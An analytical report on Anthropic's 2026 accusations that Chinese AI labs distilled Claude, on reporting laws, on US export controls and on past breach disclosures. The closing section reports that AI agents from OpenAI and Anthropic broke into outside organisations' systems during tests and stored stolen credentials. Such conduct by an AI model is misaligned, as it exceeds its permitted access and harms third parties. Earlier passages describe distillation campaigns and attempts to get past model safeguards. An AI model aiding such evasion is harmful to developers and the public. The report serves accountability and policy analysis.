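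In its September report on misuse, Anthropic accused seven companies, again with high confidence. Many of the campaigns sought Claude's reasoning traces, the steps a model writes out before its answer, because these traces are especially useful for training. The table lists the evidence for each accusation.

| Accusation | Exchanges | Evidence that Anthropic named | Main gap for outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
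| DeepSeek, February | Over 150,000 | Synchronized traffic, shared payment methods, metadata traced to specific researchers | Which metadata, and how many accounts it covered |
| Moonshot, February | Over 3.4 million | Metadata matching senior employees' public profiles | Whether any private details also matched |
| MiniMax, February | Over 13 million | Metadata, infrastructure, timing that fit its public product plans | How distinctive the infrastructure was, and how closely the dates fit |
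| Alibaba, June | 28.8 million | Operators' affiliation with Alibaba | The basis for the affiliation |
| Alibaba, September | Over 151 million | A fixed prompt that drew out reasoning, a quick move to other accounts after a ban, use of the answers to train Qwen | How Anthropic knew what Alibaba did with the answers |
| Moonshot, September | Over 23 million | Requests from customers of its Kimi models, forwarded to Claude | How Anthropic knew that customers saw Claude's answers |
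| DeepSeek, September | Over 12.1 million | Requests from DeepSeek's customers, selected by the coding tool they used | How Anthropic saw DeepSeek's selection rules |
| Zhipu, September | Over 3.4 million | A system for cleaning reasoning traces, employees' reasons for switching models | Where Anthropic learned those reasons |
| Xiaomi, September | Over 400,000 | Replayed conversations from users of its MiMo models, timing that fit a free trial | Whether an intermediary could have replayed them |
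| SenseTime, September | Not given | Transcripts bought from data vendors, use of Claude to write the training software | The vendors and the number of transcripts |
| MiniMax, September | Not given | A shell company reselling only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models | The shell company's name and its link to MiniMax |

In February and September, Anthropic published totals and descriptions of the methods, but not the underlying account lists, payment records or metadata. It said it was sharing technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. Its September report listed network addresses and domain names for some other operations, such as a dating-app fraud, but not for the distillation cases. Anthropic may have withheld this evidence to protect its detection methods, which is reasonable, but without it outsiders have to take the company's word for most of the attribution.

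The phrase "high confidence" also covers claims of very different strength. Anthropic said without qualification that Moonshot had forwarded its customers' requests. It said only that Xiaomi "may have" offered its free trial to collect data for distillation, and that the evidence "suggests" MiniMax set up its shell company for a similar purpose. Because Anthropic did not define high confidence or give a probability, a reader can reasonably take the term to mean that Anthropic thought it had good evidence, but not that it was 95% sure.

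In June, Anthropic put Alibaba's total at 28.8 million exchanges, and in September it put the total at more than 151 million. Both figures could be right, because the September count covers May to July. Even if all the earlier exchanges fell within that period, Alibaba would have had to average about 2.2 million a day from 6 June to the end of July, which is below the peak of nearly 3 million that Anthropic reported. Either the campaign grew a great deal after the letter or Anthropic later found traffic it had missed.

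### The one case involving Fable

Anthropic says only one distillation case in its September report involved a Fable or Mythos-class model. It does not identify the case, but it mentions Fable only in Zhipu's. Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, tried to extract Fable's cyber capabilities and gave up after Anthropic's safeguards made the attempts less effective. Its employees then switched to Opus 4.6 and another US company's leading model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. Anthropic says it observed no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview. That is useful evidence about large-scale copying, but it does not address the claim that a few people on Discord used Mythos Preview to build websites.

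In a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns published two days before Anthropic's report, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused Moonshot of extracting "significant" Fable 5 data to train its Kimi-K3 model. But Anthropic does not mention Fable in its description of Moonshot's campaign, and says that the vast majority of the customer requests it counted in one ten-day period went to Opus. Both accounts could be true if Moonshot bought Fable transcripts from a reseller, since that sale would not appear in Anthropic's logs. Anthropic's account probably deserves more weight on who sent requests to Fable, because Anthropic holds the records.

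The advisory names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. All but StepFun are also in Anthropic's report, but the overlap may not be independent confirmation, because Anthropic shares intelligence with the authorities. The agencies appear to have had other sources, since they name StepFun and list models from OpenAI, Google and xAI among the targets. Their sections on DeepSeek and Moonshot describe what the companies took but do not explain how the agencies linked the traffic to either company.

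The advisory also contains at least one error. The agencies say that DeepSeek used a list of US models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, and they date R1's release to early 2025. Their list includes GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in September. DeepSeek might have used them for later versions, but not within the period the agencies give. The error is a reason not to rely on the advisory for details, though it doesn't refute the accusation.

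### Replies and motives

The accused companies have said very little. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when the Chinese state newspaper Global Times published its article on the June letter, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) reports that DeepSeek and Moonshot had not commented publicly by 22 September. Silence is weak evidence of guilt, since a company's lawyers might advise it to say nothing whether or not it was guilty.

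The Chinese officials' replies described here are general and do not address particular accounts or requests. In April, a White House memo accused entities "principally based in China" of industrial-scale distillation. The Chinese embassy called the claims "pure slander", PC Gamer reports, and said that China attaches great importance to protecting intellectual property, according to TechRadar. Sputnik's *媒体：中国调查深度求索与月之暗面数据安全问题* (2026) reports that on 9 September, the day after the agencies' advisory, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning credited China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation and asked the United States not to smear China with false accusations.

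Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's Intelligence Industry Research Institute, told Chen and Zhang that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder" to hold back Chinese competitors. He also argued that distillation is a standard technique. Anthropic agrees that it can be legitimate, but objects to the false identities and the copying without permission. SenseTime was among the companies that Anthropic accused three months later, so Tian is not a neutral critic.

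Other critics accused Anthropic of hypocrisy. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, notes that Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries. The settlement might affect how much sympathy Anthropic deserves, but it is not evidence about who opened the accounts.

Anthropic's interests are more relevant. It competes with the companies it accused, and in its February statement it used the campaigns to argue for export controls on advanced chips. In its June letter it asked the government to "penalize bad behavior" by Chinese labs (Uren, 2026, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*). An accuser that wants something from its audience has reason to err toward high counts and leave out doubts. But Anthropic also had reason to be careful, since a false accusation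 against a company listed in New York could be expensive. It also admitted that some attempts to extract Claude's reasoning had succeeded.

When Lichtenberg wrote in February, Anthropic had not announced any lawsuit against the three companies. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin Global (2026) that US companies chose lobbying over litigation because neither country's law clearly defines distillation. That probably explains only part of the choice, because Anthropic could sue over false identities or broken terms without defining distillation. A lawsuit would also expose Anthropic's evidence to the defendants, as Microsoft's lawsuit did in the Storm-2139 case, and Anthropic might have trouble enforcing a judgment in China.

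The absence of US sanctions isn't good evidence that the case is weak, either. Uren cites a Reuters report that the government planned in June to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on the Entity List but held back to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

### Could it have been resellers?

Many people in China reach Claude through resellers known as transfer stations. Uren lists professors, students, developers and hobbyists among the customers, some of whom pay 70% to 90% less than the official price. Some resellers save their customers' exchanges with Claude and sell them to AI companies for training.

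A company can get Claude's answers by buying transcripts, without ever sending Claude a request. Anthropic's own account of SenseTime describes such purchases. Training a model on purchased transcripts may be wrong, but it is not unauthorized access to Claude, and one cannot tell from signs of Claude's influence in the finished model which of the two occurred.

Resellers also make it hard to count the accounts each company used. Anthropic said in February that one proxy network had managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, mixing distillation with unrelated customers' requests. If Anthropic's total of 24,000 includes those accounts, most of the 24,000 may have carried traffic from people with no connection to the three companies. The same problem affects the Alibaba accounts that also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic could still have counted the exchanges correctly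 by sorting individual requests, but it has not explained how it counted them.

Much of the February evidence fits a reseller as well as it fits an AI company. Synchronized traffic and shared payment methods suggest that one operator controlled the accounts, as a reseller would. Tens of thousands of nearly identical prompts are unlikely to have come from hobbyists, but a data vendor producing transcripts for sale could have sent them. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of the traffic moved to it within 24 hours. That might reflect a decision at MiniMax, or a reseller's customers wanting the newest model.

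The metadata that Anthropic traced to DeepSeek researchers and Moonshot's senior staff is better evidence against this explanation, but Anthropic has not said how much of the traffic contained it. If it appeared in only a few hundred requests, the employees might have been ordinary customers of a reseller that also sent the rest of the traffic.

The September claim that Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded their customers' requests is harder to explain this way. If someone typed a request into Moonshot's own website and it then reached Claude, Moonshot's systems or a contractor's must have passed it on. But Anthropic's published count of requests forwarded by Moonshot covers only one ten-day period and comes to almost 300,000, about 1.3% of the 23 million exchanges it attributed to Moonshot overall.

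An intermediary could more plausibly be responsible in the Xiaomi case. Anthropic says many of the replayed conversations had come through third-party routing services, which pass users' requests to different companies' models. A routing service could itself have saved those conversations and sent them to Claude. Anthropic may have evidence against this, but it has not published any.

### Employees acting alone, and planted clues

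Tracing an account to an employee does not show that the employer approved. An ambitious researcher might use a reseller to collect training data without asking anyone. At an assumed five cents an exchange, the DeepSeek campaign reported in February would have cost about $7,500, which one person could plausibly have paid or hidden in a team's budget. At that rate, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would have cost more than $7.5 million. Stolen keys and free credits could have made the real costs much lower, but somebody would still have had to organize the work and store the results.

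Forwarding customers' requests is also hard to hide from the people who run the service. DeepSeek's campaign averaged more than 860,000 exchanges a day for two weeks, and Anthropic says DeepSeek's systems picked out customers who used particular coding tools. One engineer could perhaps have set this up alone, but if Anthropic's description is accurate, company involvement is much more likely.

Somebody might also have planted evidence to frame a rival. The February evidence against Moonshot seems the most vulnerable to this, because anyone could copy details from senior employees' public profiles into an account. A forger could also time requests to fit MiniMax's public product plans. Other companies' observations are a good check only if those companies saw different clues, since the same false name can fool more than one company.

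The content of the forwarded requests would be far harder to fake. Anthropic says that one engineer using Kimi revealed internal code and working credentials from several major Chinese companies, and that DeepSeek passed on credentials for a Russian government database. A forger would need access to that material or to the customers' traffic, and would have to spend a lot of money to keep up the deception. Planted clues are therefore a poor explanation for the September accusations against Moonshot and DeepSeek, if Anthropic has described the requests accurately.

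An independent tester could check this by sending a unique text to Kimi through Moonshot's own website and asking Anthropic to search its logs for it. Finding the text there would rule out a reseller with no connection to Moonshot. Anthropic has not reported such a test, and a negative result now might mean only that Moonshot had stopped. But customers could still supply saved Kimi conversations from that period for comparison, if Anthropic kept the corresponding text.

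China's internet regulator can inspect the companies directly. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reports, citing people with knowledge of the matter, that the regulator is investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot sent sensitive user data to Claude. According to Stan, the regulator summoned all seven companies that Anthropic named and questioned staff at DeepSeek and Moonshot, but had not decided on any penalty by 22 September. The investigation only slightly corroborates the claim, because a regulator would probably look into such a serious public claim even if it had doubts. A published finding that customers' data had left the companies' servers would be much stronger evidence.

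### Naming a government

Anthropic attributed the campaigns to companies and did not accuse the Chinese government of directing them. The US agencies went further, writing that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". If the agencies used "likely" as ICD 203 defines it, they thought the probability was between 55% and 80%. They did not state how confident they were in that estimate. Saying that a government knew is also a much weaker claim than saying it directed the campaigns, since it can know what a company is doing without having ordered or approved it.

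The technical sophistication of an operation used to be a clue that a state was involved. Anthropic's investigators say it no longer reliably indicates who was responsible, because AI lets individuals do work that once needed a skilled team.

The hack of Jaguar Land Rover in 2025 shows how much can remain uncertain at this level. A group calling itself Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters claimed responsibility and posted screenshots of the company's internal systems, so observers assumed the hackers were Western teenagers. Uren describes a later New York Times report that the hackers were Russian, based on five people familiar with an investigation. He doubts that the Russian government directed them, but notes that a state can also protect criminals, encourage them or give them a specific task. The hackers' nationality would not show which of these happened.

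Some of the evidence against Moonshot and DeepSeek makes state direction less likely, at least for the forwarding of customers' requests. Anthropic says the requests it received included details of a Chinese police system and surveillance footage from cameras outside Chinese military facilities, uploaded by someone it thinks was probably affiliated with the military. A government that knew about the forwarding would have had good reason to stop it, and Sputnik reports that officials in Beijing are worried about this kind of exposure. Officials could still have known that the companies were distilling American models, but not that they were also sending Chinese military and police data to Anthropic.

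## When does the law require a suspected access to be reported?

A developer may have to report an incident long before it knows who was responsible, because none of the main reporting laws requires it to identify a culprit first. These laws do require some certainty that an incident happened, and most apply only if it affected specific things, such as personal data, investors or essential services.

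The table describes seven sets of rules as they stood in early December 2026. Two of them, the US rule known as CIRCIA and New York's RAISE Act, were not yet in force.

| Rule | What it covers | What starts the clock | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 33 | A security breach affecting personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | Awareness, meaning a reasonable degree of certainty | 72 hours, where feasible | The data protection authority |
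| US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | A cybersecurity incident that is material to a public company's investors | The company's decision that the incident is material | Four business days | Investors, through a public filing |
| EU NIS2 Directive, Article 23 | An incident with a significant impact on the services of a covered company | Awareness of the significant incident | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice, then a month for a final report | The national cyber response team or regulator |
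| CIRCIA (pending) | A qualifying cyber incident at a critical infrastructure company | Reasonable belief that it occurred | 72 hours | CISA |
| California's SB 53 | Access to model weights, or loss of control of a model, that causes death or injury; catastrophic harm; some deception by a model | Discovery | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state Office of Emergency Services or, for imminent risks, a suitable authority |
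| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | A "critical safety incident", a term it shares with SB 53 | A determination, or facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, and its code of practice | A serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Under the code, awareness that the model was involved | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

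### How certain is certain enough

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, says in its Guidelines 9/2022 that a company is "aware" of a breach under the GDPR once it has a reasonable degree of certainty that a security incident has compromised personal data. After a tip, the company may investigate briefly before the 72-hour reporting period begins, but it must do so promptly. The European Commission's 2024 rules applying NIS2 to cloud providers and some other digital companies use the same test of reasonable certainty.

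An anonymous claim with a screenshot would not normally meet that test. If a challenge prompt turned up in the logs, the developer would be certain that someone had access to the model, but the GDPR would still require reasonable certainty that the incident had compromised personal data.

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) uses a "reasonable belief" standard, which is probably lower. When CISA proposed its rule in April 2024, it said the preliminary analysis needed to form such a belief should usually take hours, not days. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the final rule went to the White House on 1 October 2026 and was still pending on 10 November. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

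New York's reporting period starts when the developer either determines that an incident has occurred or learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief that one has, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A developer that has those facts therefore cannot delay the deadline by putting off a formal conclusion.

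The SEC's reporting period starts later than the others. A public company has four business days to report an incident after deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The company must make that decision "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident, but a complicated investigation could still take weeks. The US Attorney General can postpone the filing if it would endanger national security or public safety.

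None of these rules expresses the required certainty as a percentage. They also don't require companies to know the full scope of an incident before reporting it, since companies can send European regulators an early report and add details later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the GDPR deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports only for breaches likely to pose a high risk to people.

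### Two weeks through a vendor's login

In an invented example, a vendor in Germany tests a restricted model for a privately owned developer in California that also has customers in the EU. From 2 November 2026, an outsider uses a vendor employee's login to build simple websites with the model. The developer receives a tip on Friday 13 November. At 3 p.m. on Monday 16 November, the outsider passes a challenge test, and the developer disables the login. Investigators find that the outsider took no personal data and that no weights left the company.

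The facts do not clearly trigger any of the rules. If all of them did apply, and the deadlines ran from when the outsider passed the test, a NIS2 warning would be due by 3 p.m. on Tuesday, the 72-hour reports by Thursday afternoon and the California report by 1 December.

| Rule | Must the developer report? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Probably not | The outsider could read people's details in saved conversations |
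| SEC | No, because the developer is not a public company | A stock market listing, if the incident is material |
| NIS2 | Unclear, but probably not | The developer counts as a cloud provider and the incident as significant |
| CIRCIA | No, because the rule is not in force | The final text of the rule |
| SB 53 | No | Catastrophic harm caused with the model's help |
| RAISE Act | No, because it is not in force | After 1 January 2027, probably the same as SB 53 |
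| EU AI Act | No under the act itself, unclear under the code | The AI Office treats the borrowed login as a serious cybersecurity breach |

The GDPR covers unauthorized access to personal data as well as theft. If the outsider opened the employee's old conversations and saw customers' names, that could be a breach even if they copied nothing. If they saw only the employee's name and work email on a profile page, the breach would probably be too minor to report, but the company responsible for the data would still have to record it internally. If the vendor was handling the data on the developer's behalf, it must tell the developer without undue delay, and the Board generally treats the developer as aware of the breach once it has been told.

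It is unclear whether NIS2 applies to the developer. The directive covers cloud computing services, among others, and takes effect through national laws. A company that lets customers run a model over the internet might count as a cloud provider, and the platforms that host other companies' models certainly do. Even if the directive applies, only a significant incident would have to be reported. The Commission's criteria include a direct financial loss of more than €500,000 (or 5% of annual turnover, if lower), the theft of trade secrets and malicious access that could severely disrupt operations. A few websites fall far short of these criteria. A developer that found a million systematic requests might have to consider whether someone had extracted its trade secrets through the model's answers.

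The EU AI Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious harm to health or property, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a violation of fundamental rights. The websites caused none of these. But under the code of practice, which is voluntary and which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed, developers have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights. It is unclear whether two weeks of access through a borrowed login is serious enough, or whether the breach must also have led to one of the harms listed in the act. A cautious signatory could ask the AI Office.

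CIRCIA might apply to a similar case in the future. CISA's 2024 proposal would cover unauthorized access that results from the compromise of a cloud provider, a managed service provider or the supply chain, whether or not it caused serious damage. A login stolen from a vendor could fit that description, but one that an employee lent voluntarily might not count as a compromise. The developer would also have to belong to a critical infrastructure sector. Many commenters asked CISA to narrow the proposal, so the final rule may be different.

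The public account of the Mythos Preview case in April mentions no stolen personal data, copied weights or physical harm, and Anthropic was not a public company at the time. If that account is complete, Anthropic probably had no clear legal duty to report the access, so the lack of a public report is not evidence that it broke the law.

### Is mere use left uncovered?

The GDPR requires reports of personal data breaches, not of mere unauthorized use of a model, and California's SB 53 mostly leaves out such use too. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights is a critical safety incident under SB 53 only if it results in death or bodily injury, so even copying all the weights would not trigger a report under that provision until somebody was hurt. SB 53 also applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so a smaller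 restricted model could fall outside it however dangerous its abilities.

The other rules depend more on consequences than on what the outsider took. Use alone can be material to investors, disrupt an essential service or lead to a serious incident under the EU AI Act. If the outsider in the example had used the model to shut down a German hospital's computers, the code of practice could require a report within two days of the developer learning that its model was involved, even if that was months after the access ended. The hospital might also have to report under NIS2. In California, the developer would have to report the attack only if a catastrophic risk had materialized, which generally means that a single incident caused more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

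New York came closest to covering unauthorized use directly. A summary on JD Supra lists "unauthorized use" among the safety incidents in the RAISE Act's original text, along with the release of weights and failures of control. Developers would have had to report an incident that caused critical harm or increased the risk of it. Under that text, using a restricted model to build websites for two weeks might not have qualified, but using it to write exploits probably would have. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment brought the law closer to California's. It also appears to have removed the separate category of unauthorized use.

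The gap in these reporting laws is therefore limited to harmless or unexplained use. It matters because a developer that no longer has the text of the prompts often cannot tell whether the use was harmful, and most of these laws would not require it to report the access merely because it could not rule out harm.

### The export restrictions of June 2026

An outsider's nationality could also have mattered for 18 days in June 2026. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to export or transfer Mythos 5 or Fable 5 to foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice to one company that it needs a license for a particular kind of transaction. In the letter, Commerce threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for failing to comply, the Miami Herald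 reports.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no specific details of the national security concern. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

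A report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards triggered the restrictions, but officials were already worried about who had access to Mythos. Duncan (2026) writes in *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* that they had considered export controls after Anthropic gave a South Korean telecommunications company access, but held off when Anthropic revoked it. The company had Anthropic's permission, so the government's concern about foreign access went beyond unauthorized users.

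Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds Commerce cited. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets Commerce require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach foreign military intelligence. That regulation concerns particular countries, including China and Russia, while the letter covered foreign nationals from every country.

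On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House of Representatives sent Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), containing twelve questions and published by Rep. Sam Liccardo's office. They asked him to identify every legal authority behind the order and to say whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process for emerging technologies. They requested the factual basis for the military intelligence risk, the technical tests behind the decision, and any evidence that other public models lacked the same abilities. They also asked whether Commerce had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first and who would decide when to restore access.

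The order depended on whether answering a prompt is an export, a question the lawmakers did not ask directly. Legion LegalTech, a US company with developers in Canada, raised it in court on 23 June. *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the company's challenge to the order. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which may have left the court with little to decide.

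### Can answering a foreign national be an export?

Under US rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country, which is called a deemed export. This requires a "release" of technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that using a model qualifies, because the user receives an answer but never sees the weights, architecture or source code. The Commerce Department said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and its regulations exclude object code, the form of a program that computers run, from deemed exports. According to Mayer Brown, three advisory opinions the department published between 2009 and 2014 led companies to treat remote use of software as outside export controls.

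Commerce's best reply may be that distillation can turn access into a transfer of technology. The Harvard essay answers that people can also reverse-engineer source code from object code, yet the rules exclude object code. Under another theory, from the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, an individual answer from the model could be controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop a regulated item. An investigator would then need to know what the outsider asked for, since an answer about building a simple website would presumably not qualify.

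On balance, the argument that ordinary use is an export looks weak. Congress was considering a Remote Access Security Act that would give Commerce explicit power over remote access, which suggests the bill's supporters doubted whether Commerce already had it. But Anthropic complied with the order, and a developer in the same position could not safely assume that a court would agree with the critics.

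If Commerce's interpretation was right, a foreign national's unauthorized use of Mythos 5 could have been an export matter between 26 and 30 June. On 26 June, Commerce allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to selected US organizations. According to Tech Policy Press, the exemption also covered the foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic. It did not mention contractors or outsiders. A Canadian who borrowed a login from an approved organization they did not work for would therefore seem to fall outside the exemption. An American who did the same would not have raised the deemed export problem.

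An investigator would need to establish which country the user was in at the time, as well as the user's citizenship and immigration status, because US permanent residents generally do not count as foreign persons. A network address in Toronto would not prove the user's location or status. Indirect use could matter too. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that companies may need to control who uses internal tools and automated agents that forward requests to a restricted model.

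The person who supplied or used the login might be liable, as well as the developer. The export regulations require authorization for any act that causes a release of controlled technology through a password or other access information, though this again assumes that a model's answer counts as a release. The regulations generally encourage companies to disclose violations voluntarily and set no deadline like those in the table.

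### Where the restrictions stand now

*U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that Commerce withdrew the license requirement for both models on 30 June, including for deemed exports. Anthropic restored access the next day. As of early December, there was no sign that Commerce had reimposed the controls, so a foreign national's use of either model does not currently raise an export issue under the June order. The reported access to Mythos Preview in April came before the order, which did not name that model.

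On 15 November, BIS (2026), the Commerce bureau that administers export controls, announced a newer rule on advanced chips and servers. The rule requires licenses for chips in data centers that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It can be confused with the June controls on Anthropic's models because it also concerns remote access, but it does not restore those controls.

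Anthropic made commitments in return for the end of the controls. Lutnick's letter of 30 June says that Anthropic agreed to inform the government of malicious activity, and Commerce reserved the right to require licenses again if Anthropic breaks its commitments. The detailed terms of the commitments are not public. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a promise to investigate significant jailbreaks or "misuse patterns" quickly and notify the appropriate officials, but gives no deadline in hours or days.

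For Anthropic, this promise may cover unauthorized use better than any of the laws in the table, because it applies even if no data or weights were stolen and no harm was proven. If an outsider used a borrowed login to write exploits with Mythos 5, Anthropic would almost certainly have to tell the government. An outsider who only built websites might not count as malicious, but relying on that interpretation would be risky for Anthropic, since Commerce decides whether it has kept the promise.

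## What do past incidents teach about when to speak and what to say?

Where no law requires a report, the developer decides when to disclose suspected unauthorized access, how much to say, and whom to tell first. For example, it can warn a vendor within hours and make a public statement weeks later.

### Reasons to speak early and reasons to wait

The best reason to speak early is to let others protect themselves. A partner that learns of a misused login can replace its keys, and a cloud platform can save logs that would otherwise be deleted. Companies with similar systems can check them for the same problem. A developer that announces an incident itself also avoids the suspicion it would face if a journalist reported it first.

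Early accounts are often wrong, and the public may blame a contractor whose login was stolen. An intruder who reads an early announcement may destroy evidence or switch to an account that investigators haven't found yet. If a claim of unauthorized access is only a boast, even a denial gives it publicity.

When a company loses its customers' passwords, a public announcement may be the only way to reach everyone who needs to change one. When an outsider uses a restricted model, far fewer people can act, mainly the vendor, the cloud platforms, the other approved users and, if the outsider wrote exploits, the maintainers of the software at risk. Private warnings therefore bring most of the practical benefit. Public disclosure matters more for trust, and for officials who need to know whether restricting a model works.

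### Four earlier breaches

In early 2023, a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI employees discussed their work, and took details about the design of the company's technology. OpenAI told its staff and board in April 2023, but not the public or the FBI. Its executives reasoned that the hacker had taken nothing belonging to customers or partners, and was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. The public learned of the breach from the New York Times on 4 July 2024.

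The first reason is fairly good, because customers could not have acted on the news. The second depended on an attribution that nobody outside OpenAI could check, though the FBI might have been able to test it. Other AI developers also got no warning that hackers were interested in their internal discussions. As this case shows, a lack of announcements is poor evidence of how often such incidents happen.

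Later in 2023, Storm-0558, a hacking group linked to China, used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read email at 22 organizations. The US State Department noticed on 15 June because it paid for a detailed log of when mailbox items were opened and had written its own alert for unusual activity. Customers on cheaper plans didn't have that log. The department told Microsoft the next day, and Microsoft announced the intrusion on 11 July, after it had blocked the key. The 25-day wait seems defensible, since an earlier announcement could have prompted the group to take more email while the key still worked. After the announcement, Microsoft agreed to give more customers those logs at no extra cost.

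Microsoft handled the explanation worse than the timing. In September 2023, it wrote that the group had probably found the key in a crash dump, a copy of a computer's memory saved when a program fails. Microsoft had not found a crash dump containing the key, and in November it told the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, that its post was inaccurate. It corrected the post only on 12 March 2024, after the Board had repeatedly asked whether it would, and the Board criticized the delay in its report the following month. For six months, customers could have believed that Microsoft knew how the key had leaked and had fixed the problem.

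Okta's 2023 breach shows how delaying private warnings can harm customers. An intruder took files from its customer support system between 28 September and 17 October. Two customers, 1Password and BeyondTrust, reported suspicious activity by 2 October, but Okta did not announce the breach until 20 October. On 18 October, Cloudflare found an intruder in its systems using a login token stolen from Okta's support files. If Okta had warned its support customers after BeyondTrust's report, even without being sure, Cloudflare could have canceled the token.

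Okta's investigators had searched only for the log entries created when someone opened a file from within a support case. Opening a file from a general file list created a different type of entry, which they found after BeyondTrust gave them a suspicious network address on 13 October.

On 3 November, Okta said the intruder had accessed files belonging to 134 customers, fewer than 1% of the total. At the end of the month, it announced that the intruder had also downloaded a report containing the names and email addresses of all users of the support system, which excluded some government customers who used a separate one. Okta had already known about the report, and its investigators had rerun it to see what it contained, but they had left on the standard filters that the intruder had removed. The intruder's file, as recorded in the log, was much larger than theirs. When they ran the report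 without the filters, the sizes roughly matched.

The evidence had therefore been in the log from the start. An investigator who repeats an intruder's request to a restricted model should likewise compare the length of the new answer with the length recorded in the log. If the log shows an answer of 9,000 tokens and the repeated request produces 300, the investigator has probably not repeated what the intruder did.

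Oracle denied a breach while journalists and security firms were still checking the claim. On 20 March 2025, a seller on BreachForums offered what they said were six million records from Oracle's cloud login servers. Oracle told reporters the next day that "there has been no breach of Oracle Cloud". Several companies confirmed that the details in samples of the data were genuine. In April, Oracle told customers that a hacker had taken usernames from two obsolete servers, which it said had never been part of Oracle Cloud Infrastructure, its main cloud service.

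Oracle's denial may have been literally true if "Oracle Cloud" meant only that service, but customers whose details were in the sample would not have read it that way. Six weeks earlier, OpenAI had replied more cautiously to the BreachForums claim, saying it had seen no evidence "to date", and this had done it little harm. A developer could make Oracle's mistake by announcing that nobody had breached its systems when an outsider had used its restricted model through a vendor.

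### The disclosures of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed within days of each other that their models had broken into outside companies' systems during tests. Both companies had to decide what to say before they knew all the facts.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by an AI agent |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own models were responsible |
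| 21 July | OpenAI publishes preliminary findings |
| 24 July | Anthropic finds three incidents of its own, a day after starting to search |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies its testing partner and tries to reach the three affected organizations |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its account |
| 10 August | Members of Congress ask both companies to publish their logs |
| 24 August | Anthropic replies |
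| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report |
| 31 August | OpenAI replies to Congress |
| 2 September | Rep. Greg Casar calls both replies insufficient |
| 9 September | Anthropic discloses a fourth incident |

OpenAI explains in its technical report how it and Hugging Face connected their investigations. On 19 July, an alert led OpenAI to misbehaving agents in its own research systems. The next day, it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, and its investigators had found one of OpenAI's server names. OpenAI went public a day later.

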